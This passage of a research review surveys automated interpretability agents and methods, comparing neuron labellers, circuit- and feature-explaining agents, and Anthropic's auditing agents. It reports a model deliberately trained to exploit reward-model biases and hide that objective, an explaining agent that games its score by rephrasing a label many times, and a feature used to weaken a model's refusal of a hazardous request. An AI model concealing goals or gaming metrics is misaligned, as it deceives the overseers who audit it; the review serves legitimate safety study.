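- Describe-and-Dissect crops the regions that activate the neuron, has a captioning model describe them, and has a language model condense the captions into candidate labels. It then generates pictures of the candidates to choose among them.

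The test was CoSy, a benchmark that generates pictures of each labelled concept and compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. Its main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a random picture of the concept activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. If two concept pictures give activations of 3 and 1, and two photographs give 2 and 0, the concept picture has the higher activation in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A useless label would score about 0.5.

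The table gives average AUCs over 100 neurons per network. The third column is for a version of LINE that skips the loop and takes the best concept from the starting scoreboard.

| Target and training data | LINE | LINE without the loop | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
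| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| DINOv3, private data | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

LINE came first on all six networks. A bug in the original code lowered Describe-and-Dissect's scores on the last two, which are vision transformers.

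However, a label can be too narrow and still get a high AUC. If a neuron responds to all dogs, the label "dalmatian" can score close to 1, because pictures of dalmatians activate the neuron and most photographs do not. LINE also had an advantage because it searched for labels with the same image generator that CoSy used to test them. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above the three competing methods.

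They added a second test that uses no generated pictures. SigLIP, another model that matches images with text, estimates how well the label fits each photograph in a dataset, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the neuron's activations. LINE again had the best average, at 0.047, against 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for each of the other two, but Describe-and-Dissect beat LINE on both Places365 networks. These correlations are all tiny, so even the best labels explain very little of the neurons' behaviour across the whole dataset.

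Without the loop, LINE averaged 0.90 on AUC and 0.045 on correlation, so most of its lead over INVERT comes from ranking class names by generated pictures rather than from Llama's proposals. In the full system, about three-quarters of the winning labels came from the ImageNet class list. Llama's rounds raised the correlation on both Places365 networks, where ImageNet names fit less well, but lowered it slightly on three of the other four networks.

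When Zaigrajew and colleagues cut the starting list of candidate labels to a random tenth, LINE's AUC fell by at most 0.06, and Llama's share of the winning labels rose to as much as 58 per cent. The language model therefore seems most useful when no good list is available.

They also tested some labels by using an image-editing model to remove the named object from photographs. Activation fell almost to zero when a volcano or a steam train was removed. MAIA's backbone decides when to try such an edit, but here a script applied the same instruction to every picture. Some edits had the familiar problem of leaving the object in place or changing something else, so a person had to inspect the results.

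### MAIA beside the cheaper methods

None of this shows whether LINE can match an agent, because Zaigrajew and colleagues report no comparison with MAIA. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used human raters to compare MAIA with cheaper methods in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*.

Many earlier studies showed raters a neuron's top-activating images and asked whether the label fitted. A label that is far too broad can pass that test: "animal" fits every image of a dalmatian. Oikarinen and colleagues instead measured the correlation between activation and the presence of the concept over all *N* images in a dataset:

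ρ = (1/*N*) Σ (*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*cᵢ* − *c̄*) / (σₐ σ_c)

Here *aᵢ* is the neuron's activation on image *i*, and *cᵢ* is the probability that the image contains the labelled concept. The bars mark averages, and the sigmas are standard deviations.

Code can compute every *aᵢ*, but people have to judge the *cᵢ*, and judging a whole dataset three times would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample would cost less but could miss every image that fits the label. A label that fits one ImageNet class fits about 50 of the 50,000 validation photographs, so a random sample of 90 would include none of them more than 90% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore showed raters more of the images on which the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate were both unusual, and corrected for the uneven sampling. They estimate that this cut the labelling cost about thirtyfold.

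The Amazon Mechanical Turk raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, which matters a lot for rare concepts. If a concept has a 1 per cent chance of being in a picture and two raters both say they see it, Bayes' rule gives only a 31 per cent chance that it is there. If SigLIP had already put the chance at 50 per cent, the same two answers would raise it to 98 per cent. Oikarinen and colleagues report results with a flat prior of 1 per cent and with SigLIP's estimate as the prior.

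The study tested each method on 100 random neurons from a late layer of each of two ImageNet networks. Two raters judged each of 90 images per label, at a cost of $0.72. The fifth method, Linear Explanations, normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat, but the study limited it to one concept, chosen using SigLIP.

| Method | ResNet-50, flat prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, flat prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior | Average |
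|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.124 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

MAIA came last on ResNet-50 and third on the transformer. Its average is practically the same as INVERT's, which uses no general model. The standard errors run from about 0.01 to 0.02, so CLIP-Dissect's lead over MAIA is clear only on ResNet-50 with the SigLIP prior. Oikarinen and colleagues ran MAIA with GPT-4o, which is newer than the GPT-4V it originally used, so these results are not due to a backbone older than the original.

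They suggest two reasons for the result. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect concentrate on the strongest activations, so their labels are too specific to cover the weaker ones. Methods built on language models also vary more in quality from neuron to neuron. On the first run, MAIA returned no description for about ten of the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and twenty of the 100 transformer neurons.

The ranking deserves some caution. Members of the team had developed three of the five methods, including the top two, and SigLIP helped produce the winning labels and choose the images raters saw. Linear Explanations still led with the flat prior, so the SigLIP prior did not determine the order. The raters were not experts, which may favour simple labels. Correlation over all images is also a demanding test for a method designed to explain peak activations. Oikarinen and colleagues think MAIA might do better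 on sparse-autoencoder features, which are more likely to have a single meaning.

LINE can't be placed reliably in this ranking by comparing it with the rivals that both studies tested, because the studies' scores for those rivals disagree. Both studies calculated SigLIP correlations for the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50. Oikarinen and colleagues report 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.187 for INVERT and 0.153 for Describe-and-Dissect. Zaigrajew and colleagues report 0.033, 0.048 and 0.066 for the same three methods, which reverses the order. The studies used different language models for Describe-and-Dissect and may have used different word lists for CLIP-Dissect, but neither difference obviously explains so large a gap. It remains unknown whether LINE or MAIA is better, and finding out would require running both on the same neurons.

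### Smaller backbones inside MAIA

Before paying for GPT-4o, Oikarinen and colleagues tried MAIA with three open models that accept images: Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion parameters, LLaVA-OneVision with 7 billion and CogVLM2 with 19 billion. They report that these models failed to write code that ran. With long prompts, the models lost track of the images and attended only to the end of the text. They also accepted only one image at a time. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that the models lacked GPT-4o's broader abilities because their training was aimed at answering questions about images.

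They ran into this practical problem while working toward another experiment, and they report no scores. The failures also concern tasks specific to MAIA's scaffold, which requires the backbone to write Python and keep track of many pictures over a long exchange. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't have to do either in LINE, where ordinary code runs the experiment and returns a list of words and numbers. A model that is too weak to operate MAIA can therefore still suggest good labels.

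Condensing a handful of captions into a label, as Describe-and-Dissect does, also appears not to need a very large language model. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the method's original model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with Llama 3.1 8B. They did not expect this to hurt performance, because the method's developers had already found that the older Llama 2 described neurons better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and about as well as GPT-4 Turbo.

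The three failures do not show that open models cannot direct an agent. Josep Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, including two of MAIA's developers, presented OpenMAIA, an agent based on open-source models, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. Zaigrajew and colleagues cite it beside MAIA as a system with free use of tools, but neither they nor Oikarinen and colleagues scored it. OpenMAIA is therefore evidence against concluding that open models in general fail in this role, but it does not settle how accurate they are. Open models are not necessarily small, so OpenMAIA is evidence about size only to the extent that its backbone is smaller than GPT-4o.

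### Autonomy, size and breadth

The systems differ in several ways at once, which limits what a comparison between any two of them can show.

| Method | Source of candidate labels | Pretrained models | What a model decides during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVERT | Human labels | None | Nothing |
| CLIP-Dissect | Preset word list | CLIP | Nothing |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Captions of cropped images | Captioner, language model, image generator | Nothing about which experiment comes next |
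| LINE | Class names, then a language model | Llama 3.1 8B, image generator | The next concept |
| MAIA | Its backbone | GPT-4o, image tools | The next experiment and when to stop |

The crowdsourced study gives no evidence that MAIA's freedom to experiment produced better labels than CLIP-Dissect's single pass. But the two systems share almost no components, so the study does not isolate the effect of that freedom. Comparing LINE with and without its loop is a cleaner test. The loop added 0.05 to the average AUC and almost nothing to the average correlation. This comparison measures the value of proposing further concepts, which is only a small part of what MAIA's backbone can do. Testing the rest would require giving the same language model LINE's fixed test in some runs and MAIA's full set of tools in others.

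Zaigrajew and colleagues varied the image generator in LINE but not the language model. Replacing Llama with GPT-4o as the proposer, with everything else unchanged, would show what a larger model adds.

The effect of broad training is harder to test because nearly every method relies on it somewhere. LINE uses Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards but is still a general model. Its role in LINE is narrow, but what it contributes, such as the link between barbells and weightlifting, comes from its broad training. Stable Diffusion XL also needs breadth because it has to draw whatever Llama names. CLIP-Dissect doesn't use a language model to generate text, but it depends on CLIP's training on a huge range of captioned images.

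INVERT is the exception, and nearly a counterexample to the one-step version of the general-model requirement. It names neurons using only human labels and a search, and it tied with MAIA when people judged the results. However, the targets were late layers of networks trained on ImageNet, and the candidate labels were ImageNet's own class names and groups of them, which is about as favourable a vocabulary as INVERT could have. INVERT also cannot return a concept that nobody annotated, and it does not check its labels on fresh inputs.

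### Why cost decides for large jobs

Oikarinen and colleagues paid about $65 to have MAIA describe 100 ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for 100 transformer neurons, or 65 cents and $1.16 each. That is affordable for a few suspicious neurons. At those rates, labelling a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features would cost between $5,300 and $9,500. Labelling 1.5 million language-model features, which EleutherAI expected to do in one pass for $1,300, would cost $1 million or more. Prices have changed since, but a method that makes many calls per feature will remain far more expensive than one that makes a single call.

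LINE doesn't require paying for a commercial model, but it is still slow. It took between 381 and 534 seconds of GPU time per neuron, so labelling 8,192 features would occupy one data-centre GPU for five to seven weeks. Generating images took 88 per cent of the time and Llama's proposals about 8 per cent, so a faster image generator would save far more time than an even smaller language model.

Methods based on CLIP avoid both drawbacks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, designed to run on whole networks. For each neuron, SemanticLens takes about 30 highly activating images, crops them to the relevant region and uses a model such as CLIP to convert each into a list of numbers. The average of these lists represents the neuron. The same model converts each candidate label into a list,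 and the neuron gets the label whose list points in the most similar direction. Once the neurons have their lists, trying a new vocabulary takes little computation. If no label is similar enough, SemanticLens assigns none, which gives investigators a shortlist of neurons that may be worth examining with an agent.

*AnyBottle* shortlists features in another way. It aims to build a small classifier that uses only a few nameable features. It starts with a sparse autoencoder's full dictionary and a conventional classifier, which serves as a teacher. In each round, it finds the images on which the small classifier differs most from the teacher. It then looks for features active in regions that the teacher relied on and the small classifier did not use, and adds the one that best accounts for the remaining difference. This selection uses no language model, and MAIA names the features only afterwards.

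From a dictionary of 8,192 features, this procedure kept an average of 34 for a task with ten everyday classes and 447 for classifying skin lesions. At the prices that Oikarinen and colleagues paid, naming these features with MAIA would cost roughly $20 to $40 for the everyday task and $290 to $520 for the lesions. *AnyBottle* recommends that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen features, and leaves the question of the names' accuracy to later work.

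The skin-lesion features may be the hardest to name. MAIA and LINE both rely on an image generator to make their test images, and Zaigrajew and colleagues note that good generators may not exist for medical and satellite images. A more capable backbone would not remove that limit, but a generator trained on the specialised images might.

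## An agent that explains circuits, compared with a single pass

MAIA and competing systems explain one neuron or feature at a time. Circuits are harder to explain because each component's role depends on the others. Algorithms such as ACDC find a circuit's components, but people still have to explain what they do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to explain the components and compared it with a one-shot pipeline that used the same model. The team includes three of MAIA's developers.

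### How the agent studies a circuit

A person gives the agent a task, 20 example prompts and a list of the components that earlier research found to be involved, so the agent doesn't search for the circuit itself. The best-known task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". The published IOI circuit has 26 attention heads, and Haklay and colleagues used 18 of them. Researchers number heads by layer and then by position within the layer, so head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

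Claude Opus 4.1 investigates each component separately, starting from attention weights and logit-lens results for ten of the prompts. In each round, it interprets the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses, and requests more experiments, giving a reason for each. It can look up token positions, read a head's attention weights, apply the logit lens to a component's output, and patch activations from one prompt into another. It can also write new prompts for these experiments. Its instructions require patching, and the run ends when it submits a final hypothesis.

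In the first results from the run on head 9.9, the head attended mostly to the person who was not giving anything. Claude considered whether the head finds the recipient of a gift, finds anyone who is not acting, or picks the first name in the sentence. To distinguish between these explanations, it tried other verbs ("talked to", "listened to"), reversed the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head finds the person who has not acted and promotes that name as the next word. This is close to the published account, in which head 9.9 is a "name mover" that copies the recipient's name. Claude also claimed that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", although no experiment had tested this.

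Once every component has a description, Claude sorts the components into groups with similar functions. It runs no further experiments at this stage.

### The test on six published circuits

In the one-shot pipeline, code ran the same tools on ten prompts, using randomly chosen prompts for the patching. Claude Opus 4.1 then described each component from these results in one pass. The single pass had plenty of evidence, including patching results that the agent had to request. Because both systems used the same general model, the comparison tests autonomy but not breadth.

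| Task | Target model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than: complete a date range with a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 neuron blocks | 2 |
| Acronyms: supply the third letter | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects: recall an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking: recall what is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

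Haklay and colleagues compared the systems' answers with the published ones in three ways. For *component functionality accuracy*, GPT-5 matched each component's description to the closest published group description. The score is the share of components matched to the right group.

*Cluster functionality accuracy* applies the same test to the descriptions of whole groups:

accuracy = (1/*m*) Σⱼ (1/|*Kⱼ*|) Σ 1[*ŷ*(*c*) = *y*(*c*)]

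Here *m* is the number of groups the system made. The inner sum counts the components *c* in group *Kⱼ* whose published group, *y*(*c*), is the one GPT-5 chose, *ŷ*(*c*). Suppose GPT-5 matches a group of four heads to the published name movers, but only three of the four are name movers. That group scores 0.75. If the system's only other group is entirely right, the average is 0.875.

To compute *component assignment accuracy*, code pairs the system's groups with the published ones so that they overlap as much as possible, then calculates the share of components in matching groups. The metric does not use the descriptions or GPT-5.

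Haklay and colleagues analysed each circuit three times and repeated the grouping five times per analysis. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Both systems reproduced much of the published work but usually did not match it perfectly. The agent did about as well as the single pass, so its extra experiments did not consistently improve its results.

Some of the tasks do little to distinguish a better investigator from a worse one. In the greater-than circuit, one published group contains all the neuron blocks and the other contains all the heads, so sorting by component type assigns every component correctly. In entity tracking, 40 of the 64 heads belong to one group, so a system that gave every head that group's description would score about 63 per cent on component functionality.

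### When the published answer is doubtful

Haklay and colleagues examined some of the disagreements and found that the published explanation was not always reliable. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, meaning that it copies information from each token to the next, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases.

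However, general text may be the wrong place to test that label, because a head's role can change with its inputs. Head 2.6 could still act as a previous-token head on IOI sentences. For this reason, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which also classifies heads by measures such as their average attention to the previous token, computes these measures on the inputs of the task under study. Classifying heads this way needs no language model, but it can only assign roles that someone has already defined.

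A similar problem affects the large group of 40 "value fetcher" heads in entity tracking. According to the published account, these heads find the object in the requested box and copy it to the end of the prompt. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 examples. Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. Head 24.5 did so in 17 per cent, and the logit lens showed a wrong object as its top prediction in 66 per cent. An agent that described this head accurately could lose marks for not matching the group's label.

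Comparing final answers also doesn't measure how well each system investigated. For example, the agent tried a sentence about a company sending a proposal to a client, to check whether an IOI head responded only to people. The one-shot pipeline could not run such a check, but it gets the same score if its description matches the same published group. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes MechEvalAgent, which assesses whether the research followed its plan, whether the experiments can be repeated and whether the findings generalise. Alternatively, both systems could predict what a head will do on new prompts, and those predictions could be checked against the head's measured behaviour. If the agent learned something useful from its extra tests, its predictions should be better.

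### Recall from training

Claude may also have memorized some answers before it ran any experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked it to describe the IOI circuit from memory, it named 16 of the 18 heads and gave their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

This was easy to miss in the ordinary runs because Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, though a one-shot description did call head 9.9 a "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes on IOI, so Claude did not simply repeat everything it knew.

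Guessing can produce a similar result without recall. There are a limited number of plausible ways to find an object in a list of boxes, and Claude often proposed roughly the right algorithm even though it repeatedly said it did not know the entity-tracking circuit.

To find out how much the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the tool results for IOI. They shuffled the values in each result (for example, by reassigning a head's attention weights to random tokens) and mixed the two versions:

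(1 − *α*) × original result + *α* × shuffled result

At *α* = 0 the systems received the real results, and at *α* = 1 they received only noise. Both systems' accuracy changed little up to about *α* = 0.7 and then fell sharply. If Claude had relied on memory alone, accuracy would not have fallen, so the experiments must have mattered.

The reason accuracy held up at lower noise levels is less clear. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the right name and 0.02 to each of ten other tokens. At *α* = 0.7, the right name keeps about 0.25, while the token that receives the shuffled peak gets about 0.57. In a single prompt, this would be misleading. But if the shuffled peak lands somewhere different in each prompt, the right name still stands out across all ten prompts. Claude could therefore have recovered the answer from the noisy data, but it could also have filled the gaps from memory,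 and the test doesn't show which it did.

The fall in accuracy at high noise does not rule out recall either, because Claude might remember the circuit and still defer to results that contradict it. Repeating the test on a circuit Claude does not know would be a useful control. If accuracy held up under the same amount of noise, there would be less reason to suspect recall in the original test.

### Circuits with known programs

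Another way to reduce the risk of recall is to avoid famous circuits. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers that carry out known programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. The programs show the true role of each of the 163 components. They left out two IOI models because an agent might remember the answer.

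Their agent, HyVE, also receives the circuit in advance. Its scaffold fixes the order of work: observe a component, propose a hypothesis, test it by intervening on the component, and try again if the test refutes it. The backbone plans the experiments and writes the code. Khan and colleagues tried four backbones:

| Backbone | Correct role | Description quality | Correct task | Code ran without error |
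|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The first column shows scores for choosing one of five broad roles for each component. The most common role covers 72 of the 163 components, so always choosing it would score 0.44. Two language models judged the descriptions and the overall task, and the lower of their scores counted.

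Qwen, a smaller open model specialised for coding, was not far behind at choosing roles but did much worse at describing components and working out the task. Failed code can't fully explain this, because GPT-5.4's code failed more often. Picking a role from a short list may be easier for a backbone model than explaining a component in words. But Qwen differs from the other three models in both training and size, and the table does not show which difference matters.

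Khan and colleagues found that the agent's first hypothesis was usually consistent with the observations when it used one of the stronger backbones. Failures came more often during testing, from incomplete plans, code errors or hypotheses that the agent never resolved.

### A score based on swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a measure that requires no published answer and no judge. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the target model's output. One set of weights in a head (query and key, or KQ) determines which tokens it attends to, and another (output and value, or OV) determines what information it copies. Code swaps each set separately and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. The distance between heads *h₁* and *h₂* is the average of the two effects:

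dist(*h₁*, *h₂*) = ½ (√JSD_KQ(*h₁*, *h₂*) + √JSD_OV(*h₁*, *h₂*))

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities before and after the swap. It is zero if the probabilities are identical and increases the more they differ. Haklay and colleagues measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 examples.

They then used these distances to calculate a silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a grouping separates unlike things. For one head, the score is

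*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

where *a* is its average distance from the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, the experts' groups averaged 0.21, the agent's 0.03, the single pass's −0.08 and random groups −0.28. The best single-pass run matched the experts' 0.21, while the agent's best run scored 0.12. Across the five circuits with scores, the agent had the higher mean on two and the single pass on three. Most of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so this measure also shows no consistent advantage for the agent. The greater-than circuit has no score, perhaps because its eight heads all belong to one published group.

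The measure does not check descriptions, so a sensible grouping would score just as well with false explanations. Two heads that have little effect on the output may also look alike even if they do different things. On coloured objects, even the experts' groups scored only 0.02, and it is unclear whether the groups or the measure is at fault. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept, but it shows that ordinary code can do part of the checking. A standard clustering program could probably form the groups from the same distances, though a person or model would still have to explain what each group does.

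### An agent that finds and explains features

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report that their agent, InterpAgent, does beat a single pass. It studies sparse-autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models. A supervising language model directs two parts, one that finds interesting features and one that explains them.

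MAIA and the circuit agents need a person to say which components to study. InterpAgent's FeatureFinder automates some of this choice. It takes prompts grouped by, for example, language and uses statistical tests to find features that are more active in one group than in the rest. A language model then screens the candidates, and for the Semitic languages it kept 6 of 3,394. Most of the search is therefore a fixed procedure, although someone still has to choose the groups.

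Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also tried FeatureFinder on a network in which other researchers had identified four neurons that help close quotation marks in Python code. FeatureFinder found two of them in under two minutes, while the manual analysis took about a day. In a safety example, they used a discovered feature to weaken the target model's refusal of one hazardous request without weakening its refusal of an unrelated one.

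The second part, FeatureExplainer, starts with a one-shot label based on top-activating examples. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, measures the activations and revises the label, up to four times. Seven measures then rank all the labels. The same language model writes the one-shot label and the revisions, so the comparison is again a test of autonomy.

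| Explaining model | Features | One-shot label ranked first | A revised label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

These gains look large because each one-shot label had to compete with up to four revisions. If chance decided the ranking of five equally good labels, a revised label would come first 80 per cent of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are very close to 80 per cent, and the result for GPT-4o mini is well below it. With Claude, the one-shot label came first for 17 per cent of features, and each of the four revisions came first for between 17 and 23 per cent.

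A fairer test would have the model write five one-shot labels and keep the best, a control like the ten-agent baseline for SAIA.

Revision clearly helped in some cases. One feature responded to informal French, but its one-shot label mentioned only knowledge and technology. All four revisions mentioned French. But the ranking can be noisy. Two of these revisions were nearly identical, both describing informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, and each was tested on prompts written for it. For one, the prompts expected to activate the feature did so more strongly than the controls, by 2.53 standard deviations. For the other, the controls activated it more strongly, by 0.72 standard deviations.

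With GPT-4o mini, the full process cost 34 times as much as a single pass, though that was still only $0.006 per feature.

### Do the two results conflict?

In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne compare the two approaches more directly, on features. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 both for an agent and for Delphi, EleutherAI's one-shot labelling library. They scored each label by how well a language model could use it to predict which text activated the feature.

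| Study | What they explained | Evidence for the single pass | Agent against single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haklay and colleagues | Components of six circuits | Results from every tool | About equal on agreement with published work |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | 1,960 feature tests | Top-activating examples | Best of up to four revisions ranked first in 64–83% of cases |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | 27 features | Activating examples | 81.6% against 83.8% on predicting activations |

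The agent and Delphi each had the best label for 13 of the 27 features. Human experts had the best label for one and averaged 67.6 per cent, partly because the scoring favoured simple labels. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent at identifying activating sentences. The experts' label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 per cent.

The agent adapted to this scoring. In one run it rephrased a label 45 times for a 2 per cent improvement, without running more experiments. It also made little use of steering, which could have revealed a feature's effect on the output but would not have raised the score. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 per cent of the features they examined are better explained by their effect on the model's predictions than by the text that activates them. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a newer agent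 that revises both kinds of explanation. In the 27-feature study, a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

The sizes of these effects can't be compared directly because agreement with a published explanation, rank among five labels and success at predicting activations are different quantities. Even scores with the same name may not be comparable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that scores for automated feature explanations depend heavily on how researchers set up the scoring.

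But the circuit and feature results largely agree. Haklay and colleagues found no consistent benefit from autonomy, and the win rates that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report are about what we would expect if revision made no difference on average, or lower. Their individual examples show that an agent can fix a bad label, but not how often it does.

Autonomy may matter more when the single pass starts with poor evidence. In MAIA's experiment on classifiers that relied on backgrounds, GPT-4V did much better when it could run its own tests than when it saw only top-activating images in a single pass. In the circuit study, the single pass already had patching results, so there was less for the agent to discover. The tasks and models differ too much to be sure that this explains the difference in results. A direct test would keep the backbone and targets the same and give the single pass increasing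 amounts of evidence, to check whether the agent's advantage disappears.

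## Anthropic's auditing agents and their use on released models

An auditing agent examines a whole model to find out whether anything is wrong with it, whereas MAIA and the circuit agents study components that a person has chosen. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built several auditing agents and runs them on its new models before release. Most of the evidence on how well these agents work also comes from Anthropic.

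### A game with a known answer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an unwanted objective and to hide it. They then asked four teams of researchers to work out what was wrong.

Developers often train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train a chat model to earn high scores from it. Reward models have biases, so a chat model can sometimes earn a high score with a reply that people would not want. The model in the game did this systematically, and its objective is known as reward-model sycophancy.

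*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired this objective. Its pretraining data included synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases without admitting it.

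The other five biases tested whether the model had learned a general objective or only 47 separate habits. According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, a software vendor's summary of the research, the model exploited those five too. The model's secrecy also fitted the objective, since one listed bias was a strong dislike of replies that admit to flaws in this kind of training (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

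Maxim AI reports that three teams had the model's weights and training data, and that all three found the objective by discovering the synthetic documents. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. Three successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. The teams could not repeat the game to narrow that range because they already knew the objective.

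Anthropic argues that agents avoid this problem, because many copies can start from the same state with no memory of earlier runs. Researchers can measure a success rate, remove one tool and measure again. After 100 runs, a success rate of 13 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. These measurements require a known answer, because otherwise nobody could tell which of the agents' reports were right.

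### The investigator

In July 2025, Anthropic announced three auditing agents, each directed by a general language model.

| Agent | What it starts with | Tools | Test targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | An instruction to find the cause of a model's misalignment | Chat, training-data search, interpretability tools | The hidden-objective model | Succeeded in 13% of single runs and 42% of pooled ones |
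| Evaluation agent | A description of one behaviour | Access to the target, a coding assistant | Ten models with one quirk each | 88% of runs produced a working test |
| Red-teaming agent | Ideas for conversations | Conversation with the target | Ten models with one quirk each | Found 7 of the 10 quirks |

The investigator does the most open-ended work. It chooses what to ask the target, which training documents to search for and which internal features to examine, then writes a report. In one run shown by Anthropic, the interpretability results suggested that the target recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator confirmed this by chatting with the target. A run takes three to eight hours, according to Boyer's reading-group notes on the study, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025).

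A run succeeds only if the report establishes that the target has learned about the reward-model biases. Listing odd habits involving chocolate and bottled water is not enough. Anthropic reports a success rate of 13 per cent under realistic conditions, and VentureBeat quotes a range of 10 to 13 per cent from the full study.

Even so, the investigator's instructions to find the root cause of the misalignment revealed that there was something to find, a hint that an auditor of a new model does not get. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game. The company says it took measures against overfitting but warns that the results may still be unrepresentative.

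### What pooling adds

In single runs, the investigator's main weakness was fixating on an early hypothesis. To address this, Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and passed their findings to another agent, which continued the investigation. This raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Different runs pursue different leads, so the final agent is less likely to start with only one wrong idea.

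According to Boyer, the second agent started with ten randomly chosen reports. If each report has a 13 per cent chance of containing the answer, at least one of the ten will contain it with probability

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

If each report has a 10 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of the ten is right is 0.65. The pooled agent's 42 per cent is well below both figures. If the ten reports came from the same realistic setting, the second agent must often have been given the right answer without adopting it. Unlike the ten-agent control for SAIA, it had no score for choosing among explanations, so it had to judge which report was most convincing.

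Pooling also takes more agent time. Ten runs of three to eight hours each add up to 30 to 80 hours before the second stage begins, although they can run simultaneously.

The agents had other weaknesses that pooling does not directly address. Anthropic says they sometimes lost track of their progress during long investigations, in ways a person would not. Boyer adds that they failed to page through long tool results and that it was hard to get them to use their tools as intended. Ordinary code can help with some of these problems, as MAIA's experiment log does.

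### Search, sparse autoencoders and the hidden documents

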